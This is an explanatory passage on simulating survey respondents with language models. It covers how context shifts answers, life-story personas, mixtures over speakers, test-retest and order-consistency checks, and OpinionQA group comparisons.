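An early experiment surrounded survey questions with text that had no apparent connection to them. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave psychologists' questionnaires about values to gpt-3.5-turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT. In some runs, the model first had a short conversation with a simulated user about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. In others, the questions appeared as Python, C++ or LaTeX code, as a configuration file or as ordinary chat. In a third set of runs, the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre came before each question. They repeated every questionnaire with 50 different orders of the answer options.

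The conversations and the formats each shifted the model's scores on all ten personal values and all six cultural dimensions. The model scored higher on indulgence after talking about jokes than after talking about grammar, and lower on benevolence when the questions were written in C++ than when they were written as chat. The music paragraphs shifted nine of the ten values and four of the six dimensions. Many of these changes were larger than those psychologists had measured in people over eight years of early adulthood. Kovač and colleagues therefore described a language model as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than as an individual with stable values. A perspective in this sense can be that of a person, a log file or a program with thousands of contributors.

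This is close to a mixture over authors, but the main experiment used a post-trained model, and some of its results fit Bayes' rule poorly. People who write C++ may well have different values from people who chat, but the music paragraphs all came from the same encyclopedia, whose editors presumably have much the same values whether they are describing jazz or gospel. Perhaps the model associates gospel with churchgoers and predicts the answer one would give. Or certain words in the context may make related words more probable, without any inference about an author.

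Later work has mostly repeated the finding with assistants. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that assistants such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed some of their stated beliefs as they read or did research. Its tests include 51 political questions on topics such as gun control. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), models chose between two options after reading an opinion from Reddit. Swapping the opinion for its opposite changed the probability of a choice by 56 percentage points on housing, 40 on energy and 28 on work. Even a neutral text about working arrangements raised the preference for remote work by 8 points. Someone following Bayes' rule would have to consider why the context included a text on that subject.

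The nearest later test on base models, *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), put a true or a false statement before factual questions and compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. False statements lowered accuracy the most, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 79.4% to 22.4% on one set of questions. A mixture over authors would behave like this, because someone who has just written a falsehood is more likely to write another. But accuracy also fell after true statements, and even after the model's own earlier answer. A true statement should make a well-informed author more likely, so this part of the effect needs a different explanation. Some of the shifts in questionnaire scores could have the same cause.

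### A country label drawn at random

If someone picks a country at random and writes it on a questionnaire as a label, each label is equally likely whoever filled the questionnaire in. By Bayes' rule, a reader who knows the label was chosen this way should ignore it when inferring who the respondent is.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, tested the prediction on five assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They showed the models ten answers from each of 72 respondents, drawn from six countries in a large international values survey, and asked them to forecast the same person's other answers. The results counted seven of those other answers, on subjects such as signing petitions and which kinds of people the respondent would not want as neighbours. Each prompt had four versions: one with no country, one with the respondent's true country, and two with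 the same randomly drawn country. One of those two gave no explanation, and the other stated that each country had an equal chance of selection, independently of the respondent.

The forecasts moved towards the displayed country by 0.214, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between that country and the average of the six. This figure was the same whether the prompt gave no explanation or disclosed that the label was random. The disclosure therefore made no measurable difference (0.0003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.016 to 0.017). The movement varied by model, from 0.09 for DeepSeek's to 0.36 for Google's.

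The true country improved the forecasts, lowering the Brier loss (the sum of squared differences between forecast and outcome, on a scale from 0 to 2) by 0.040. Lyu and colleagues had selected questions on which a person's country helps prediction, so the gain would probably be smaller on others. The random labels raised the loss by about 0.011, which was not clearly different from zero. The models used real information about a country, but they didn't discount a label that the prompt described as worthless. A survey researcher therefore can't assume that a model weighs each part of a prompt by its value as evidence. The audit covers only assistants, which may treat any label in a prompt as a hint about what the user wants.

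### Interviews and stated traits

An interview layout signals to a base model that a participant's answer comes next, which makes text from other sources, such as advertisements and answer keys, less likely but still possible. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) describes interviews with base models to obtain life stories. Some replies had to be discarded because they contained program code, markup or other text that nobody would say in an interview.

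The participant in an interview can also state a trait, for example by mentioning in an earlier reply that they are a Republican. Older base models hardly responded to such statements. In a second experiment, Kovač and colleagues told 16 models which values a respondent held and measured how much higher those values scored than the others, with 0 meaning no effect. On the questionnaire about personal values, the base model LLaMA 65B reached 0.09 at most. An instruction-tuned Llama model of about the same size reached 0.52, and a version of gpt-3.5-turbo reached 0.68. The method may have hidden part of the base model's response because it counted only the most probable answer letter. If the stated values raised the probability of one answer from 0.2 to 0.3 while another stayed at 0.4, the recorded answer would not change.

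Grief-Albert and colleagues found a much clearer response in recent base models, using sampled free-text answers. They stated one of six traits in the interview: Democrat, Republican, very liberal, very conservative, upper-income or Protestant. For each of the 15 pairs of traits, they compared the total variation distance between the model's two sets of answers with the distance between the corresponding groups of real respondents. Pairs that were far apart among people tended to be far apart in the base models too, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but the models' distances were only about 70% as large. For the corresponding assistants, which they instructed to play a participant with the trait, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.59 and the distances were about twice as large as among people.

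The mixture account may explain the 70%. Suppose a stated trait moves only part of the author weight to the group with that trait, and a share λ stays on the same background authors whichever trait the text states. The background cancels when one compares two traits, so the distance between them is 1 − λ times the true distance, and λ = 0.3 gives 70%. Keeping some background weight is reasonable because a person who claims to be a Protestant in a text may be joking or may be a character in a novel. However, a model that has learned little about how Protestants answer would also understate the difference. The real shrinkage may be greater than 30%, because with at most 100 answers per question, chance alone makes two groups look somewhat different.

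### Binding a model to a life story

If each sentence shifts the weights a little, a long text should shift them a lot. Binding means supplying enough context that the model keeps writing as one kind of speaker. Moon and colleagues' Anthology method does this with life stories, which they call backstories.

First, a base model writes life stories in response to a plain question such as "Tell me about yourself", because academic wording would make highly educated narrators more likely. Moon and colleagues published about 10,000 of these stories. One narrator is in their sixties and grew up poor in the backwoods, sometimes with nothing for breakfast but powdered milk and a sweet drink mix. Their mother would spend the last money before payday on roses, when the narrator would rather have had bread. The story never states the narrator's political party or income, but it makes some survey answers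 more likely than others.

The second step is to ask each narrator the demographic questions, which gives a probability for every trait. In the third step, a program matches the stories to the real survey's respondents. The score of a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. If a story's narrator is a woman with probability 0.9, over 65 with probability 0.7 and without a degree with probability 0.5, its score for a woman over 65 without a degree is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. One version of the matching uses each story only once. The other, called greedy matching, gives each respondent the highest-scoring story, even if other respondents get the same one.

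Finally, the model answers the survey with the story and the respondent's traits in its context. Its earlier answers also appear in the context before each new question, so they become part of the evidence about the speaker. *Anamnesis* (2026), a software platform for such surveys, works the same way by default.

Moon and colleagues compared the method with two shorter descriptions of the same respondents: a biography that lists their traits in sentences and a list of demographic questions and answers. They used two base models and six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, with greedy matching for the life stories. For comparison, the last column gives the distance between two random halves of the human sample.

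| Survey | Base model | Biography | Question list | Life story | Human halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine, 2016 | Llama 3 70B | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Politics, 2021 | Llama 3 70B | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.359 | 0.429 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement, 2021 | Llama 3 70B | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.081 |
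| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.237 | 0.395 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

With Llama, life stories came closest to the public's answers on all three surveys, but they never beat the better short description by more than about 10%. With Mixtral, the plain biography did better than life stories on two of the three. Moon and colleagues say their method consistently outperforms the others, but their Mixtral results contradict this. Their headline improvements of 18% in distance and 27% in consistency come from a different comparison, between greedy matching and assigning the stories at random. Every method was still at least two and a half times as far from the public as one half of the human sample was from the other.

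In the random matching condition, the prompt combined a respondent's traits with a stranger's life story. On the 2016 survey, this put Llama at a distance of 0.270 from the public, further than either short description did without a story. Since adding the wrong story increased the distance, the model must have been using the story as well as the list of traits.

The method depends on base models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes an attempt to use it with instruction-tuned models. When asked about themselves, those models described an AI, even when the prompt presented the question as raw text to continue. In terms of the formula, Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context, which then determines little more than the speaker's goals. They also found a shorter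 method for base models, which is to give the model a sample of what a particular person has said in a conversation. This can make the model keep talking like that person, and the experimenter can ask about demographic traits afterwards.

### Why a few traits leave many people possible

Many studies describe a respondent by four or five traits, such as sex, age, education, region and party. Even six independent traits, each with four equally common values, would divide the roughly 260 million adults in the United States into 4,096 groups of about 63,000 people. Members of the same group would still disagree on most survey questions.

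A model that continues from such a description can therefore answer as a different person in each run. Given "a Protestant woman of 45 from Ohio", it may mention a brother in the army in one run and say that she is an only child in the next. Kang and colleagues argue that this is not an error. The description fits both kinds of women, and each run follows a different subset of them. To keep questioning the woman who has a brother, the experimenter has to include the brother in the context for every later question, because the text is the model's only record of the first run. A long life story helps because it settles many such details in advance.

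Repeated runs alone can't show whether variation in a model's answers is an error. If a model agrees with a statement in six runs out of ten, the description in the prompt may fit people who disagree with one another, and a perfect simulation of them would vary in the same way. To call the variation an error, we would need to know how much real people with those traits vary.

### Whether a description helps predict a person

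The largest test of stated traits gives little support to the idea that they identify a particular person. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, the material and one participant's responses. In one experiment, for example, participants pressed one key for real words such as "seaplane" and another for made-up words such as "bunkpunk". Binz and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to each participant's actual responses.

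They then put an interview before the transcripts, in which the participant gave details such as age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. The details barely helped either base or instruction-tuned models, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 in Cohen's d (a difference measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). The result was the same for experiments on development, where age is known to affect how people respond.

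One reason may be that the transcripts already revealed a lot about the participants. They contain about 125 responses per person on average, and a model that has read the first hundred has better evidence about the person than their age and nationality. Most of the tasks were also unlike opinion surveys, and a person's nationality may matter more for views on immigration than for recognising compound words. The study by Lyu and colleagues, where the true country improved forecasts of individual answers, used the kind of questions on which country ought to help. So Psych-201 is strong evidence that a short description does not improve every prediction about a person, but weaker evidence against using one in a survey, where the model may have no earlier answers to use.

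The study's main result is that base models predicted people's responses better than the post-trained models developers had made from them. This held in nearly every direct comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. On average, instruction-tuned models did worse than base models by 0.11 standard deviations, models trained to reason by 0.14 and models trained to process images by 0.07. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Post-trained models also give less varied answers, but Binz and colleagues show that this doesn't fully explain the gap, because the models' most probable answers matched people's less often too. Further training can also make a model's predictions better. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of this data, improved by 0.28 on experiments that its training had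 not included.

### A group, a stereotype or a person

A context picks out a group if the answers from many runs match the range of answers in that group, including its internal disagreements. If the answers that distinguish the group from others come up too often, the result is a stereotype. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the assistants produced stereotypes, with groups twice as far apart as real ones. The base models made the opposite error and produced groups that were less distinct than real ones.

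Fan and colleagues use a formula that deliberately exaggerates the effect of context. They multiply the probability of a continuation without the context by (p with context / p without context)^γ, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With γ = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. In the example of the three groups, the added sentence lowered agreement from 58% to 49%. With γ = 2, agreement would fall to 41%, about twice the original shift. With any larger γ, it would fall below the rate of the group the sentence pointed to. Fan and colleagues note that the results are no longer faithful probabilities. Nothing suggests that post-training literally applies this formula, but it shows how a model could get the direction of a group difference right and still greatly overstate its size.

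A context picks out a person only if the answers fit together across questions as one individual's would. Moon and colleagues checked this with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to related questions vary together. For Llama with life stories, alpha was 0.71 on the 2016 survey, against 0.78 for the human respondents, and 0.74 against 0.83 on the survey about AI. On the political survey the two were almost equal. These simulated respondents were somewhat less coherent than people, whereas the simulated personality questionnaires that Kang and colleagues describe showed traits that were too closely correlated. Neither result shows whether a model can answer as a particular individual. Moon and colleagues matched every story to a real respondent but compared the answers only in the aggregate. The person matched to the story about the roses also answered the Pew questions, but the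 published distances do not show how often the model gave the same answers.

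## One undecided speaker or a divided population

Suppose a base model gives "agree" a probability of 0.58. This could mean that 58% of the people who might be writing always agree and the other 42% never do. It could also mean that the likely writers are all alike, and each would agree 58 times out of 100. A researcher who samples a thousand answers will count about 580 agreements in either case. Sampling more answers would give a more precise estimate of the probability, but would not show which of the two explanations is correct.

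Polls of people are ambiguous in the same way when they record only one answer per person. Wu and Xiao (2026) note in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* that a 60% share could come from stable differences between people or from each person giving that answer 60% of the time.

### What the number could stand for

The 58% may be the share of some population that agrees. It may instead reflect uncertainty about who is speaking, if the speaker has a settled opinion that the context does not reveal. Or it may reflect the indecision of one speaker, who would answer differently on different occasions.

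The share of a population that agrees with a statement is easy to confuse with the probability that one speaker agrees, because the two often have the same value. If 58% of a town agrees, the right probability for a resident picked at random is also 58%. But if the context is one woman's diary, the model may still give "agree" a probability of 58%. This can be a sensible guess about her, even though it doesn't describe the share of any population. Only a poll of a real population can show whether the probabilities the model assigns to possible authors match the shares in that population.

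*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses a coin that lands heads 58% of the time to distinguish several quantities that researchers read from a language model's probabilities. A model that continues text about coin tosses should write "heads" as often as people do, which may be more often than coins land heads. A forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible should say "heads" every time. This is correct for 58% of tosses, while saying "heads" at random 58% of the time is correct for only 0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 51%. The answer "58%" is right only when the question asks for the coin's probability of heads.

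People often answer surveys the way the forecaster does. Someone who is 58% sure that a policy works will probably say yes every time a pollster asks, rather than saying no 42% of the time. A model that reproduced this person perfectly would put nearly all its probability on "yes". An answer distribution therefore reflects a speaker's indecision only if the speaker would waver between answers, not if they are merely unsure.

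Wording can also change which quantity the model should produce. Wagner and Abend compare the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with a question about which word is most likely to follow it. The probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows the bare sentence in text, but after the question it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation. Likewise, if 58% of people agree with a survey statement, the probability of "agree" after a prompt ending "Most people would say" should be close to 1, because a well-informed author would complete it that way almost every time.

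Wagner and Abend recommend estimation, which means asking a model to state the probabilities. If a tenth of a population thinks the Earth is flat, they would rather have one reply that describes the division than a model that asserts the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Estimation also measures something different, because a stated 58% is one speaker's belief about a population, and that speaker may be wrong or belong to the minority.

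### Asking the same speaker twice

A second answer from the same speaker helps. Imagine putting the question twice to one speaker, who forgets the first answer before giving the second. The three groups from the earlier example, which agree at rates of 80%, 40% and 30% and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, lie between a population with fixed opinions and a single undecided speaker:

| Who might be speaking | Agree once | Agree both times | Give two different answers |
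|---|---|---|---|
| People with fixed opinions | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| One undecided speaker | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The three groups | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If opinions are fixed, anyone who agrees the first time also agrees the second time. For the undecided speaker, the two answers are independent, so the probability of agreeing both times is 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.336. For the three groups, it is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.386. The correlation between the two answers is 1 for fixed opinions, 0 for the undecided speaker and 0.20 for the three groups. This correlation, which survey researchers call test-retest reliability, equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between speakers.

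Two answers are not always enough to distinguish one population from another. Suppose 20% of people have fixed opinions, with 58% of them agreeing and 42% disagreeing, while everyone else has a 58% chance of agreeing each time they are asked. Two agreements in a row are just as likely in this population as with the three groups. A longer series can distinguish them, since the probability of ten agreements in a row is about 12% in this population and 5% with the three groups.

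*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* compares how often people and simulated respondents change their answers when asked the same questions twice. It uses a survey in which 622 people answered 14 policy questions and most answered them again ten days later. People moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. When an instruction-tuned Qwen model answered from descriptions of the same people, with common methods for making its answers more varied, it switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, about twice the human rate. With nearly every method, a Gemma model switched less often than people did.

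The Qwen respondents switched answers more often than the Gemma respondents, but they may not be less decisive. The two answers came from separate draws that shared only a description. As with the Protestant woman from Ohio, each draw may follow a different person who fits that description. The extra switching may therefore come from uncertainty about who is speaking, even if each possible speaker has a firm view.

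### Exchangeable answers

A series of answers, such as those to a repeated question, is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on their order, so "agree, agree, disagree" is as probable as "disagree, agree, agree". *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the formal definition, in which every reordering of the series has the same joint distribution.

Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable series of yes-or-no answers always has the same probabilities as a process that first draws a rate at random and then draws every answer independently at that rate. In a survey, drawing the rate amounts to drawing a speaker with that rate. Anyone who expects exchangeable answers can therefore treat them as a mixture over speakers with fixed rates. The theorem concerns only the probabilities, so it does not show that a network represents any speakers.

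This can also reveal answers that do not come from such a mixture. If 58% of single answers are "agree", the probability of two agreements must be between 0.34 and 0.58 for any mixture of speakers with fixed rates. A lower value would mean that a first "agree" makes a second less likely, as it might for a person who worries about having been too agreeable.

Falck and colleagues point out that the probabilities for one next answer cannot separate uncertainty about how often the speaker agrees from the randomness that remains once that rate is known, but a series of answers can. With the three groups, the probability of agreement starts at 58% and rises to 79% after five agreements in a row. It then levels off at 80%, because by then the speaker almost certainly belongs to the group that agrees 80% of the time. The remaining 20% is the randomness in how a speaker from that group answers.

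Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, build a method for opinion polling on this distinction. They treat what is unknown about a person as a set of missing answers and train a model on series of questions and answers from many people. The model simulates possible replies and picks the question that should reduce the uncertainty most. During training, they shuffle each person's answers because they assume the order does not matter, a property called exchangeability. Ordinary language models are not trained for exchangeability in this way.

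### When a model copies itself

If a researcher asks a base model the same question twice in one text, the first answer is in the model's context when it gives the second. This makes a repeated answer hard to interpret. The model may repeat "agree" because it has inferred what sort of person is speaking, or because a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

Even a little copying between answers can make one undecided speaker look like a divided population. Suppose the model expresses one undecided speaker but copies the previous answer one time in five and answers afresh otherwise. The probability of two "agree" answers in a row is then 0.58 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.58) = 0.385, practically the same as for the three groups. If the model only ever copies the latest answer, a longer series can distinguish the two cases, because the correlation between the first and tenth answers is almost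 zero with copying but still 0.20 with the three groups.

A model that copies from further back may be impossible to detect this way. Suppose that after n answers it picks one of them at random and repeats it with probability n/(n + 4), so it copies one time in five on the second answer and one time in three on the third. This process, called Pólya's urn, is exchangeable, so by de Finetti's theorem it has exactly the same probabilities as a mixture over speakers with fixed rates. In that case, no number of answers to one repeated question can show whether the model is copying or learning about the speaker.

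Falck and colleagues tested how a model's own output affects its later predictions, though they did not isolate copying. They showed models 50 results of a weighted coin and had them continue the series. Over the next 25 results, most models behaved roughly as a Bayesian learner would. Over 100, they departed from this more often, and their predictions drifted although they had received no new data. The tests included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because those two had been instruction-tuned. This suggests that a short run of answers from a base model is better evidence about the speaker than a long one.

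Starting a new text for each answer prevents the model from copying its earlier answers but may also change the speaker, as in the Qwen test. A compromise is to keep one text and vary the question, including pairs of statements that a consistent person would answer in opposite ways. Someone who agrees that taxes are too high should disagree that they are too low, while a model that repeats itself would agree with both. Many questionnaires for people include such reversed statements to catch respondents who agree with everything.

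### Asking in both orders

With two different questions, B and C, there is another check that needs no human data. The probability of agreeing with both can be worked out in two ways:

P(B) · P(C | B) = P(C) · P(B | C)

If a model assigns a 58% probability to a speaker agreeing with statement B, and 70% to the speaker agreeing with statement C after agreeing with B, the probability of agreeing with both is 0.58 × 0.70, or about 41%. If the model assigns 50% to agreement with C when C comes first, it must assign 81% to agreement with B after agreement with C, because 0.50 × 0.81 is also about 41%. If it assigns 60% instead, the probability of agreeing with both is 30%, and the two figures can't both be right for any one population.

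Wu and Xiao ran this check on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev is a decision model, not a base model, and it returns a probability for each option without writing any text. In each of two cases, they gave Jev the answer to an opening question and asked two more questions in both orders, using two-option questions from the Pew surveys. In the first case, the two questions were about the state of race relations and what to focus on to improve them. Reversing their order moved 11.9% of the probability to other combinations of answers. In the second case, about credit-card debt and car loans, it moved 8.8%. The same request could return slightly different probabilities, but across all the responses they collected, reversing the order moved at least 8.6% in the first case and 6.5% in the second.

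A difference of 11.9% between the two orders means that at least one is 6.0% or more away from the truth, whatever the truth is. Both were much further off, with a total variation distance from the survey of 30.7% when race relations came first and 24.2% when they came second. Predicting each answer separately, without showing the model the other one, gave a distance of 23.1%. Separate predictions agree in both orders by construction, so a model can pass the check without being accurate.

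The check needs more care with a base model, because question order also affects people's answers. A model that continues an interview transcript may answer differently after a question about discrimination because a real participant would. A fair test with transcripts therefore compares the model with people who received the questions in each order. Wu and Xiao's prompts avoid this difficulty by presenting the earlier answers as facts on record about a respondent and asking what the same respondent answered elsewhere in the survey.

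### Whether simulated answers fit together

A model can match a survey of real people on every single question and still get wrong which answers go together. In an example from Wu and Xiao, 28.0% of respondents in the Pew data had both credit-card debt and a car loan. Given the share with each kind of debt, the overlap could have been anywhere from 0 to 40.6%. When Jev predicted one answer and then used it to predict the other, the overlap was 16.1%, so a lender who relied on the simulation would miss a large share of the people with both.

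Drawing each answer separately is the simplest way to lose these connections. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work. They scored each model on how closely the correlations between its answers to different questions matched those of 263 real employees, with 1 being a perfect match. The 47 text-writing models, which answered the whole questionnaire in one text, had a median score of 0.73. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.92. Fourteen decision models, which return a separate distribution for each question, scored between 0.15 and 0.66 when their expected answers were rounded to the nearest option. Drawing each answer at random from its distribution lowered the score of every decision model, and more than halved it for seven of them, but brought the results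 for individual questions closer to people's.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.57 when it wrote out its answers and 0.34 as a decision model. The prompts and other settings also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found a similar trade-off in models they had fine-tuned on two large international surveys. Models that answered each question alone closely matched the share of people who chose each answer, but the answers of one simulated respondent hardly fitted together. On one set of questions about values, Cronbach's alpha was off by 0.36 on average. Showing the model its earlier answers reduced this error to 0.08 but made the shares less accurate in 11 of 12 tests. Huang, Li and Shao then reweighted the completed questionnaires until the shares were right, which largely preserved the links between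 answers.

Assistants that answer as a described person tend to give opinions that are too strongly correlated. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did among people. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the comparison, differed most from people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports the same tendency for 14,000 simulated respondents from 28 European countries. The descriptions determined the simulated answers far more than they determined the answers of the real people described.

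Making the answers more random lowers these correlations by adding noise, which also makes each respondent less consistent from one day to the next. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, the methods that lowered correlations on Qwen left test-retest reliability at only 33% to 59% of the human level. When the researchers forced the simulated respondents to answer consistently, the excess correlation returned. It worked better to give each respondent lasting departures from their party's line, such as making a Democrat more conservative than most Democrats on climate policy. People in real populations differ in this stable way, but a single answer distribution does not distinguish these differences from noise.

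A study can also report correlations without simulating whole respondents. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, had a small assistant answer as ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives, and drew 500 separate answers per question for each group. They then computed how the groups' average answers varied together. The resulting pattern correlated at 0.158 with that of the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.090 for versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of the groups, although these versions matched people's answers to single questions more closely. Two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999 on the same measure. The models did poorly, but the test concerns differences between ten group averages. It can't show whether, within a group, the people who agree with one statement also agree with another.

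None of these 2026 studies tested a base model as developers release it. Moon and colleagues report figures for base models from their 2024 tests of life stories. They measured error by subtracting the table of correlations between people's answers from the simulated table, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. With seven questions, an error of 1 means a typical correlation is off by about 0.15.

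| Survey | Base model | Biography | Question list | Life story | Human halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine, 2016 | Llama 3 70B | 1.107 | 1.183 | 1.070 | 0.418 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.075 | 1.008 | 0.851 | 0.418 |
| Politics, 2021 | Llama 3 70B | 1.073 | 1.032 | 0.973 | 0.411 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.851 | 0.911 | 0.981 | 0.411 |
| AI and human enhancement, 2021 | Llama 3 70B | 0.809 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.327 |
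| | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.092 | 1.086 | 0.951 | 0.327 |

Life stories gave the smallest error in five of the six rows, sometimes by very little, but the error was still two to three times that between two halves of the human sample. It is also doubtful that the stories themselves accounted for the smaller error. With Llama, assigning the stories at random on the 2016 survey raised the error from 1.070 to 1.362, as expected. With Mixtral, however, random stories gave a slightly smaller error than matched ones (0.814 against 0.851).

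These errors have no consistent direction. Cronbach's alpha was mostly lower for the models than for humans, which suggests that the models' answers were too weakly correlated, but two models from 2024 and a handful of questions are too few to show whether that is typical of base models. Each answer also remained in the context when the model answered the next question, so some of the correlation may come from copying earlier answers.

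### When consistent speakers seem inconsistent

An average over consistent people can look like one inconsistent person. Let p be "The government should raise taxes on high incomes" and q "The government should spend more on hospitals". Three groups of equal size answer as follows:

| Group | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and spend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tax only | Yes | No | No |
| Spend only | No | Yes | No |
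| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds of the population accept p and two thirds accept q, but two thirds reject "p and q", so the majority's judgments are inconsistent even though no group contradicts itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure that treats all people alike and all statements alike can turn every set of consistent individual judgments into consistent collective ones.

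A base model that mixed these groups in equal parts would give "yes" a probability of 0.67 for p, 0.67 for q and 0.33 for "p and q". These probabilities are coherent. The contradiction appears when a researcher records only the most probable answer to each question and reads the three answers as one speaker's opinions. Sampling each answer in a separate text doesn't help, because a "respondent" assembled from three such samples would contradict itself 48% of the time, even though no speaker in the mixture does.

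A contradiction between answers from separate contexts is weak evidence that a model's speakers are confused. Probabilities that no mixture of consistent speakers could produce would be stronger evidence. If two thirds of the speakers accept p and two thirds accept q, at least one third must accept both, so a probability of 0.20 for "p and q" could not come from consistent speakers in those proportions. However, the wording of a question may change the proportions, and a question that joins taxes to hospitals could draw on different authors than a question about either one alone.

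Asking all three questions in one text is a better test. Before the first answer, each group has a weight of one third. A "yes" to p rules out the group that only wants to spend and lowers the probability of "yes" to q from 0.67 to 0.50. If the speaker also answers "yes" to q, only the group that wants both remains, and the probability of "yes" to "p and q" rises from 0.33 to 1. If a base model often produced "yes" to p and to q and then "no" to "p and q" in the same text, it would not be writing as a member of any of these groups.

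## Which people base models resemble when none is named

A researcher can also give a base model a survey question without any life story, party or country, and compare its answer distribution with those of many real groups. The closest group is not necessarily the one whose view the model expresses by default. The first large comparison of this kind named the groups that the models most resembled, but later work showed that the method would have picked out much the same groups if the models had answered at random.

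### The closest groups in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues called their set of 1,498 Pew questions OpinionQA. The questions come from 15 polls held between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from gun ownership to driverless vehicles. The set also contains the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as widowed people, Hindus and people who did not finish high school. For each question, Santurkar and colleagues took the Wasserstein distance W between the model's answers and a group's, divided it by the largest distance possible with N options, which is N − 1, and subtracted the result from 1. A group's score is the average over all questions:

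score = average of 1 − W / (N − 1)

Identical distributions score 1. The invented public in the opening section is at a distance of 0.50 from the model on a question with four options, so it would score 1 − 0.50/3, or 0.83.

Four of the nine models were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The others had further training on human demonstrations or ratings. The table gives the scores of three base models and of text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's tuned models:

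| Group | ada | davinci | j1-jumbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.708 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate degree | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.794 | 0.716 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.796 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.705 |
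| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.792 | 0.721 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.818 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.698 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes and little schooling, of political moderates, and of Protestants, Catholics and people of no particular religion. They matched the answers of older and widowed people less well. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the four models resembled one another because their training data came from similar snapshots of the internet, and therefore from similar pools of writers.

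OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberals, graduates and people with high incomes. The raters OpenAI had hired to judge replies for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated, and hardly any were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues noted the resemblance but did not claim that these raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models. They attributed the low scores of text-davinci-003 to a lack of variation in its answers. On most questions it gave one option a probability above 0.99, often the most common answer among liberals and moderates. For example, it put 99% on approval of Joe Biden, although Democrats disagree about him far more than that.

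Each of the 60 groups matched the public better than any model did. The models also matched some groups only slightly better than others. For ada, the scores for the lowest and highest income groups differed by 0.026, which on a question with four options is less than a tenth of a step along the scale.

### Answers that follow the letters

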